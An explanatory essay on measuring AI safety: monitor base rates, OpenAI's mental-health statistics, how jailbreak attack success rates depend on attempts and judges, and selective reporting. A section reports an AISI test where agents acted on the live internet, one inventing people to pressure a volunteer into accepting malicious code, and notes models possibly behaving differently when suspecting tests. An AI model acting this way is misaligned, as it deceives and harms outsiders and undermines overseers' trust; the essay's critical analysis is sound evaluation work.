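Researchers who had worked on the card replied that they had not trained the model against a fixed set of alignment tests in this way, and that they had never meant the assessment as proof that the model was safe. They had also tested earlier versions, and thought a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some point. This implies that unsafe models pass less often than safe ones, which is the right kind of claim, but they did not estimate how much less often.

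Testers can estimate how often their procedure catches unsafe models by running it repeatedly on a positive control, a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The estimate may still be too high, because a model that hides its behaviour when it detects signs of a test is harder to catch than a control that doesn't. Testers also need to know how often the procedure wrongly flags safe models, which may be hard to measure when nobody is sure which models are safe.

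### A monitor that is right 99% of the time

Rare failures cause a different problem for a monitor that examines real traffic. Suppose a service handles a million items, and 100 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 99% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
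| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor makes 99 correct catches and 9,999 false alarms, so only about one flag in 100 is correct. The company could truthfully describe one catch and report that the monitor catches 99% of harmful items, without telling readers about the burden of the false alarms. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, each correct catch takes about eight and a half hours of review. If the company blocks every flagged item automatically, it blocks around 100 harmless items for each harmful one.

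The monitor may still be worth having. It reduces a million items to about 10,000, which a second, slower check can then examine. If the second check had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first's, it would correctly flag 98 failures and raise 100 false alarms. If both checks tended to flag the same harmless items, far more false alarms would remain.

*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes the case of a co-author's daughter, who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder she tested positive for affects about 1 baby in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, she certainly had it. If the test gives a false positive for just 1 healthy baby in 13,000, the probability that she had the disorder falls to 4.9%, because false positives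 are then about 19 times as common as true ones.

A record of 13,000 babies with no false positives can't distinguish those two possibilities, and the rule of three, though cautious about the test's accuracy, can make the disorder seem too unlikely. Winkler and colleagues calculate that the rule's upper bound on the false-positive rate, 3 in 13,000, would put the baby's probability of having the disorder at only 1.8%, compared with 5.3% under their own best estimate of the rate. For an AI monitor, assuming a high rate of false alarms could likewise lead staff to dismiss a flag that deserved attention.

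### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI met these difficulties when it estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the task to testing for a rare disease and warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers. OpenAI published the estimates in October 2025, together with results for an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model.

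| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Compliant replies in automated tests, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

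A compliant reply follows OpenAI's own guidelines for such conversations. The suicide figure in the first row counts users whose conversations contain explicit indicators of planning or intent. The baseline also differs between rows. The automated tests and the estimates for real use compare the update with an earlier version of GPT-5, whereas the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to provoke bad replies, and states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In these tests, 9% of replies about suicide were still non-compliant. Applying that rate to everyone who raises the subject would probably overstate the number of bad replies considerably.

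The selection also makes the two versions harder to compare. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. It then ran the August version on the finished tests, so chance failures in the original replies shouldn't explain much of the gap. But tests built from the old models' weaknesses include few of the different weaknesses a new model might have. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had, disallowed replies fell from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11%. These reductions of a little under half are substantial, but much smaller than the improvement suggested by the rise in compliance from 27% to 92%.

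Because so many people use ChatGPT, even tiny weekly percentages represent many people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied the percentages to 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.2 million with signs of heightened emotional attachment. These groups overlap, so the three figures can't be added to get a total. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* applied the same 0.15% to 900 million users and got more than 1.35 million people with suicidal plans or intent, which assumes the share had not changed in almost a year.

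At this scale, even a low error rate misclassifies many people. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged only 0.05% of users as suicidal, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT causes distress, since many people are in distress whether or not they use it. Platformer cites a finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

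A large relative improvement can also leave many bad replies. OpenAI estimated that the update reduced non-compliant replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use, but gave neither the rate before nor the rate after, so readers can't tell how many remained. If 3% of the 1.2 million people had received such a reply each week before the update, a 65% reduction would lower that number from 36,000 to 12,600. If the starting share had been 0.3%, 1,260 people would still receive one each week.

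### Criticism and later figures

Three former officials of American consumer-protection agencies, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), objected that OpenAI had not explained in detail how it identified problem conversations or committed to regular updates. They also criticised it for choosing its own measures and for offering single snapshots, from which the public can't tell whether harm is declining. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, called the figures a "great first step" but complained that they came "without comparison to rates from the past few months", according to Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*. He suggested quarterly reports in an essay reprinted in DT Next's *Moral hazard*.

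The criticism about method seems right to me, because a figure as small as 0.15% could shift as much from a change in the detector as from a change in users' behaviour.

Clinicians also disagreed about what counts as a good reply. Pairs of experts agreed in 71% to 77% of cases, while two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The 39% reduction in undesired replies therefore depends partly on whose judgement OpenAI used.

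OpenAI's main updates in 2026 contain no new estimates of how many users are in distress. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. These results also came from deliberately difficult internal tests. The announcement omits the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

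In October, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relayed more informative figures from a Wall Street Journal report. According to OpenAI, its newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Outside researchers have also found improvements, which makes it harder to attribute the whole improvement to OpenAI's choice of tests. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce apparent delusions.

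### Better replies and better outcomes

All these tests measure what the chatbot writes. A better reply helps someone in a crisis only if they read it, take it seriously and act on it, and if the help they seek is available. Platformer points out that users can easily ignore a message that suggests a crisis hotline. Following every guideline therefore doesn't guarantee that a reply will change anything, and even a reply that breaks one may lead someone to call a friend.

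In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is a measure that stands in for the outcome researchers care about. Kaur notes that such a measure supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the people concerned. OpenAI's announcements don't show that compliance with its guidelines predicts whether users recover, seek help or harm themselves. A benefit is plausible because the guidelines draw on clinicians' advice, but its size is unknown.

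OpenAI has published one figure that comes closer to measuring users' behaviour. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, the company reported in October 2026 that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. The article gives no comparison rate, and many of those chats might have ended just as soon without a reminder. OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from a random share of eligible conversations and comparing the two groups.

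The same article describes how the non-profit Common Sense Media tested alerts that should tell parents when a teenager discusses suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Across more than a dozen accounts, the alerts often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that the testers may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, while Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough. So few accounts can't establish how often alerts fail among millions of users, but a test of the chatbot's replies alone wouldn't check whether parents are alerted.

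Measuring the most serious outcomes would require very large studies. If 1 in 10,000 distressed users came to serious harm in the following month, and better replies prevented a third of those cases, a study would need about 1.2 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but a chatbot company rarely learns what happens to someone after a conversation ends, and deliberately giving worse replies to people in danger would be indefensible. Researchers could instead use health records, under strict privacy protections, to compare regions that received an update at different times, or the weeks before and after it arrived. However, other changes over the same period could explain part of any difference.

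## Attack success rates in red-team reports

If a chatbot responds harmfully to a certain kind of request 1% of the time, and its replies are independent, someone who sends 100 such requests has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. A red team could truthfully report either figure as its success rate.

### How red teams build the rate

A red team starts with a list of harmful results it will try to obtain, called goals, and usually writes each one as a request. It makes one or more attempts at each goal, and a judge decides which replies count as successes. The team then combines the attempts at each goal into one result, commonly by counting the goal as achieved if any attempt succeeded.

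Despite its name, the attack success rate usually gives the share of goals achieved, which can differ greatly from the share of attempts that worked. Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts at each of 100 goals, and the judge flags 100 of the 10,000 replies, so that 1% of attempts worked. The team achieved 1% of its goals if all the flagged replies concern one goal, but 100% if each goal has one flagged reply. Readers need the results for each goal to know which happened.

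The rate per attempt is more useful for estimating how often ordinary users will get a harmful reply by accident. The rate over many attempts better indicates what a determined attacker could achieve. However, an attacker may never get 100 attempts on a service that suspends accounts after a few refused requests.

The number of attempts also affects how well a safety intervention appears to work. Suppose that retraining halves the chance of success per attempt, from 1% to 0.5%, for every goal:

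| Attempts per goal | Goals achieved before | Goals achieved after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 49% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | under 1% |

The developer would be right to say that retraining halved the attack success rate, and a critic would be right to say that it made almost no difference to a persistent attacker. If retraining had instead completely blocked attacks on half of the goals and had no effect on the rest, the reduction would be 50% in every row. Testing with both few and many attempts would help a developer tell which kind of improvement it had made.

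### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. The paper treats each rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack achieves a certain kind of goal under certain conditions. Comparing two rates makes sense if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the rates measure those probabilities accurately (measurement validity).

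Attack success rates aren't comparable when one attack gets more tries than the other, and testing more requests doesn't fix this. Chouldechova and colleagues find this problem in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two jailbreaks, or ways of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The new method had a success rate of 89% and an established rival 31%, but the new method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The new method may still be better, but these figures can't show that.

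Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve by sending the same 100 requests to two versions of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. They collected 49 replies to each request under each of 49 combinations of the settings that control how random a model's replies are. Under nearly all the combinations, about 20% of single replies counted as successes. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose as the replies became more random, because the successes spread across more requests. Many requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally, while others succeeded less often.

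Chouldechova and colleagues then took 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 at a very high level of randomness. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% on this model with a similar number of attempts, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, a jailbreak that needs 50 attempts to reach 60% may be no better than sending the unaltered request 50 times.

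Readers can spot such mismatches only if they know how a team calculated its rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions were often ambiguous and the accompanying code often omitted the calculation.

### Harmless requests and uneven judges

Chu and colleagues intended each of their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues think some of the requests don't violate the policies under any reasonable reading, such as those for tips on using adult dating apps or for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many only asked whether the model could do something, without asking it to do it.

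Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. That finding is much weaker if the models were mainly answering permissible questions. Chouldechova and colleagues' reassessment also relies on judgement, but they explain their verdicts so that readers can disagree. Success rates are also hard to compare across categories, because nobody has checked whether requests in different categories are equally hard to get answered.

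A developer could also lower the attack success rate on such a test by training its model to refuse every question about dating apps, which would not make the model any safer.

Even with well-chosen requests, a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's replies. The error rates in the table follow from their figures.

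| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share of real successes that the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy of the judge | 80% | 80% |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge's mistakes roughly balance out for System A, but for System B it mostly counts failed attacks as successes. Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true success rate. They subtract the share of failed attacks wrongly counted as successes from the reported rate, then divide by the share of successful attacks correctly counted minus that same share of failed attacks. For System B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. Learning those shares requires checking a sample of the judge's verdicts on each system separately, which Chouldechova and colleagues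 found that studies of jailbreaks rarely do. A developer comparing a chatbot before and after retraining would need a separate check on each version.

The choice of judge can change which model appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

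### Three judges, different budgets and a plain baseline

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much such choices matter within a single study. They tried eight jailbreaks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and compared three judges:

- A keyword check counts a reply as a success if it contains no stock phrase of refusal.
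- A trained classifier gives each reply a risk score.
- A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, follows written criteria on whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing.

The keyword check counted one jailbreak as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96%), the classifier in 94 (63%) and Qwen3 in 4 (3%). The jailbreak ranked first of the eight jailbreaks under the first two judges and last under Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies to it and found that 31 merely restated the request, which is not a refusal but doesn't help anyone do harm.

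For another jailbreak, Qwen3 was less strict than the classifier. It labeled 56 of 150 cases as successes, while the classifier labeled none. No single correction could therefore convert one judge's rates into another's.

Giving two jailbreaks the same response budget, the number of replies an attack may collect for each request, reversed their ranking on one model. The first had scored 64% with up to 25 replies, and the second had scored 32% with only one. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. They also reduced the first jailbreak's separate searches from five to one, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.

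The baseline without a jailbreak also rose with repeated sampling. When Llama 2 answered each of the 50 plain requests once, none of the judges counted a success. With 100 answers per request, the keyword check counted at least one success for 100% of the requests, the classifier for 80% and Qwen3 for 50%.

The 0% and 50% success rates from Qwen3 are compatible. If every request had the same chance of success, a 50% rate after 100 replies per request would imply a chance of about 0.7% per reply. A test with one reply to each of the 50 requests would then produce no successes about 70% of the time.

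A judge's mistakes also add up over many replies. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would report successes for about 40% of requests after 50 replies each, even if every reply was harmless. With 100 replies, an error rate of 0.7% would be enough to produce the whole 50% success rate. One of the researchers read replies and estimated that about 42% of requests had a real success, which suggests that judging errors are not the main explanation. But this estimate was informal and used no fixed criteria, and nobody has independently checked how accurately Qwen3 judges these replies.

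Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing plain requests with the same settings and the same number of replies as the attack, so that readers can see what the attack adds to repeating a plain request. They don't claim statistical significance because they did not repeat the full experiment. Two of their three models date from 2023, so the rates are a poor guide to how vulnerable current models are. The disagreements between judges are more likely than the rates to recur, since other researchers still use similar judges.

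### A reproduced failure and a blocked attack

Chouldechova and colleagues say their criticism doesn't apply to red teaming that seeks only an "existence proof" of bad behaviour. A reproduced failure refutes the claim that a safeguard blocks every attack of a certain kind, but not the claim that it blocks 99% of them. It also gives no success rate, because the red team may have needed three attempts or 30,000 to find the failure.

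A single blocked attack is almost no evidence that a defence works, because most attacks fail even against weak defences. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests without a filter and 99% with one. A refusal is only 0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04 times as likely with the filter as without it, so showing readers one refusal gives them almost no reason to believe the filter works. A harmful reply is five times as likely without the filter. Even a long series of blocked attacks can give false confidence, because defences that do well on fixed tests can fail against attacks designed to beat them.

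### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a set of failures and the number of runs that produced them. It had been testing how well AI agents could solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated company networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents went beyond the simulation and took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. This was a test of ability, not a red-team exercise, but it raises the same questions about how to count failures.

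AISI ran the challenges 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. It reports the number of runs for two models and states that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions came from a single run. The remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
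| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs would give 16%, about twice the 8% of runs in which anything went wrong. That overall rate doesn't describe any of the models well, because it depends on how many times AISI ran each one.

The runs were not independent. AISI found that later agents discovered and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, so one agent's misbehaviour could make another's more likely. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the 95% intervals that assume independence, which are roughly 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The five other models averaged only about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in 20% of runs would show no misbehaviour in nine runs about 13% of the time.

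The 19 actions also differed in kind. AISI's summary describes them as targeting real people and organisations, but a passage of the technical report quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) uses the broader phrase "unsanctioned action on the live internet". GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, registered accounts with six outside internet services, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real harm.

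This case drew much of the press coverage. Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026) opened with the invented identities, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* emphasised deception in its headline. AISI found no unsanctioned actions in 112 of the 122 runs, and only one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's model contained any, but the headline of Moon's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (2026), in Engadget, could easily give readers the impression that both companies' models did this routinely. Some coverage made the proportions clear, and iTnews gave all three totals near the top of its article.

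The case still deserved attention because it showed that at least one model trained to behave well needs to be told not to deceive people. AISI had not given its agents that instruction, and says it was previously unclear that such models needed it. AISI claims only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and says it can't yet tell how likely it is elsewhere.

### Why the test rate is not a deployment rate

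The 21% for Mythos 5 is the share of runs that went wrong when AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters meant to prevent misuse) and given the agents open access to the internet. The challenges were hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks encourage such behaviour, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

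Switching off the filters makes sense when testers want to know what a model can do, but the results then describe the model without one of its main protections. AISI would have to repeat the test with the filters on to find out how many of the 10 runs they would have stopped.

A deployment rate also depends on how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. If one task in 10,000 resembled AISI's test and 21% of those went wrong, they would account for about two incidents in every 100,000 tasks. The test doesn't measure how often the other tasks go wrong, so the total could be much higher. iTnews reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 transcripts of its past evaluations. A count of similar incidents in those transcripts would help show how unusual the July runs were, but it would still cover only tests, many of them with older models or tighter limits on internet access.

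*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's October follow-up, shows how much the rate can change with the conditions. The researchers placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that resembled the incident, again with the filters off, and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. The rate for Mythos 5 is almost three times the July figure, even though it covers only this one serious action. One likely reason is that every scenario began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge, so the agents started out stuck.

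The models' suspicions could have raised or lowered these rates. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and a model may attack more readily if it thinks no real people are involved. Suspecting a test of its behaviour may instead lead a model to hold back. Newer Anthropic models suspected such a test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0% for Opus 5.5 reflects better behaviour or better recognition of tests.

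The models also gave different reasons for stopping short of an attack. In their written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mainly described an attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles it had met or expected. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify this reasoning, but they infer that models deterred by obstacles might attack more often where attacking is easier. If so, GPT-5.5's record of no attacks doesn't reliably predict what it would do with better tools or an easier target.

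## Reporting rules and whether they work

A developer can omit a failed conversation from an announcement or leave a whole failed test unpublished, and readers can't tell that anything is missing. Measuring how much such omissions distort a body of research requires a second, complete record, such as the one American drug regulation has produced.

### Antidepressant trials on file and in print

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, and afterwards report the results those methods gave. FDA statisticians then run their own analyses of the raw data.

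*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) covers 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, drawn from FDA files. The researchers looked for a journal article about each trial and compared the FDA's verdict on the primary outcome, the main measure named in advance, with the result the article reported first.

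| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have concluded that 94% of the trials favoured the drug. According to the FDA, 51% did.

In the trials behind the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the drug had not done significantly better than a placebo on the primary outcome. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a favourable result on another measure. Each article could be accurate about the result it featured, just as the conversation the chatbot company quoted was real.

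When Turner and colleagues combined all the trials of each drug, every drug worked better than the placebo, but the benefit was smaller than in the journal articles. They measured it as an effect size, the difference between the average results of two groups divided by the spread of results among patients. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the complete FDA files, so the published benefit was about a third too large. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%.

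In the FDA's data, the published trials alone had an average effect size of 0.37. The omission of unpublished trials therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and the way the articles presented their results accounts for the other 0.04. A rule that forced companies to publish every trial but let them choose which result to feature would have fixed only part of the problem.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Some of the 22 may also have had flaws that made a real benefit hard to detect, a more innocent reason for not publishing them. Turner and colleagues reply that well-funded companies had run the trials to international guidelines, and that patients who took part at some risk deserve a public explanation. These are good reasons to publish even a flawed trial, though they don't rule out flaws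 as the reason some went unpublished. But flaws can't explain why 11 articles featured something other than the planned result.

Turner and colleagues probably counted slightly too many trials as missing, because they ignored articles that covered several trials. They also had to treat the first result in each article as the main one, since few articles named a primary outcome.

Favourable wording adds to the distortion. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including the same 74. The FDA considered 52 of them negative or questionable, and 25 of those were published. Ten of the 25 were presented as positive, and another five articles reported the negative result but concluded in the abstract that the treatment was effective. Someone who read only the abstracts of the 77 published trials could have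 counted 67 successes (87%), while the FDA counted 53 in all 105 (50%).

### Papers accepted before the results exist

Journals can stop rewarding researchers for positive results, though they cannot require researchers to submit every study. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes a format that does this by splitting peer review into two stages. Researchers first submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. If reviewers approve these, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the evidence fairly. The researchers then run the study, usually after registering the plan in a public repository, and submit the full paper. In the second stage, reviewers check whether the study followed the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, but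 they may not reconsider whether the study was worth doing.

A parapsychology journal published papers in this way for 17 years, until 1992, before the idea became as popular as it is now. Parapsychologists had good reason to worry about the kind of filtering that Martin Gardner described in his story of a hundred telepathy experiments.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles drawn at random from papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

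Suppose ordinary studies also succeed 44% of the time and journals publish every success. For 96% of published studies to be successes, journals would have to publish only about one failure in 30. In the antidepressant files, three of the 36 failures were published as failures, or one in 12. For missing papers to account for the whole difference between 44% and 96%, they would therefore have to be even more common in psychology than in the drug trials.

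Other causes probably contributed. Some researchers may have tried several analyses and reported the one that worked, or rewritten their hypothesis to fit the result. Chambers and Tzavella add two explanations that don't involve the format reducing bias. Researchers may test riskier ideas when they know a journal will publish their study whatever the result, and the format may attract people who were already careful to avoid biased reporting. To separate these explanations, Chambers and Tzavella suggest comparing how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand, and comparing papers of both kinds by the same researchers.

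There is also some evidence about the quality of Registered Reports. Other researchers tried to recalculate the results of 35 of them from the shared data and code, and succeeded for 57%. An earlier attempt with ordinary articles succeeded for 31%. The format evidently doesn't prevent errors, and both samples were small.

Journals have adopted Registered Reports more readily than researchers have used them. When Chambers and Tzavella wrote, 295 journals offered the format, but only 81 had published a completed report.

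### What a plan on file can change

*Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, a textbook chapter, explains that a registered plan should state the research question and methods, and specify the primary outcomes and analysis closely enough that researchers can't adjust them later to improve the results. The plan should be public and dated. Registering it doesn't by itself oblige anyone to publish the study.

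American law first required registration of some medical trials in 1997, and the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. In 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors made registration a condition of publication. A 2007 law also required researchers to report results.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study with 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive and 7 of the 15 negative trials as negative. For the older drugs, they had reported roughly one in ten negative trials as negative. The average effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, so the journals exaggerated the effect by about a fifth, down from about a third for the older drugs.

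The timing is consistent with the new rules having worked, but the newer trials were also larger. They had a median of about 440 patients, three times as many as the older ones, and a large trial may be harder to leave unpublished.

The list of trials in the 2022 paper allows a more direct, though very small, comparison. It gives a registry number for 8 of the 15 negative trials. Six of those eight appear to have been reported in an article that agreed with the FDA, compared with one of the seven trials without a number. But five of those seven tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the difference may have more to do with that drug's history than with registration.

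The published articles on the other two registered trials, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, conflicted with the FDA's verdict. Registration didn't prevent this. A public plan helps readers catch a switched outcome only if someone compares it with the article.

Results from psychology also suggest that a plan alone has a limited effect. Researchers compared 193 studies that had a registered plan with 193 similar studies that had none. They expected fewer positive results among the registered studies but did not find fewer, although the registered studies typically had larger samples. Two earlier comparisons did find fewer positive results among registered studies, 64% against 79% in one and 48% against 66% in the other, but both included Registered Reports in the registered group.

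Part of the explanation may be that all 386 studies had been published, so the comparison left out any registered study that found nothing and was never written up. A Registered Report avoids this problem because the journal has already agreed to publish it.

Checklists set out what researchers should report once a study is finished. Under the CONSORT 2025 statement, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, researchers should report the number of people assigned to each group and the number analysed, any changes to the planned outcomes, and each effect with a measure of its precision. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a person died, they should report both the absolute and the relative effect.

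The CARE guidelines do a similar job for doctors' reports on single patients. A report that follows them includes the patient's history, a timeline, the diagnosis, the treatment and what happened afterwards, which makes it much easier to check. But the guidelines don't require doctors to state how many similar patients they treated or how they chose this one. An AI developer that modelled its featured transcripts on CARE would document each case well but could still leave out how many transcripts it chose from.

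### Registering tests of AI safety

Selective reporting probably biases published AI research in two directions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a preprint that surveys 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, points out that successful new attacks make attractive papers, while failed attacks and failed replications often go unpublished. Developers have the opposite incentive. They can emphasise the defences they tested and omit attacks they never ran or would find awkward to disclose. A reader who averaged the two literatures would have no reason to expect the biases to cancel out.

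Ulurmak and Kurban want researchers to register the protocols of attacks and defences before running them, to preserve null results (tests that found no effect), and to publish a record of which version of a model they tested. The version record matters because a chatbot can keep its name while its developer changes the model, the filters or the hidden instructions behind it. Their proposal has no official standing. They don't test whether it would work in AI, so the best evidence for it still comes from medicine and psychology. They share the protocol of their own survey only on request.

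They also list what a report on a safety test has to specify before anyone can interpret the result:

- which behaviour counts as harmful
- what the attacker can see and use, such as earlier replies or the model's internal workings
- how many attempts the attacker gets, and when the attempts stop
- who or what judges the replies, and how the judge treats partial compliance
- what the defence costs in refused harmless requests and lost usefulness
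- which version of the model ran, with which settings, instructions and tools

The chatbot company could put all this into a one-page plan before its test. The company would specify the 1,000 conversations, the two versions, one reply per conversation, and the judge. It would make the number of harmful replies the primary outcome and promise to publish both that number and the number of harmless questions the chatbot refused. Suppose that harmful replies then fell only from 60 to 58, while users rated the new version as much more polite. The company would have to report the small drop in harmful replies first, whereas without a plan it could announce a success in politeness.

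Reporting by developers and researchers still falls short. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Ulurmak and Kurban also cite the 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. The industry's average score fell in that edition.

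Ulurmak and Kurban also gathered public evidence on ten well-known models, four that only their developers can run and six that anyone can download. They found that seven of the models had directly reported results for single attack attempts, but only two had them for 100 attempts, which is closer to the number a determined attacker would make.

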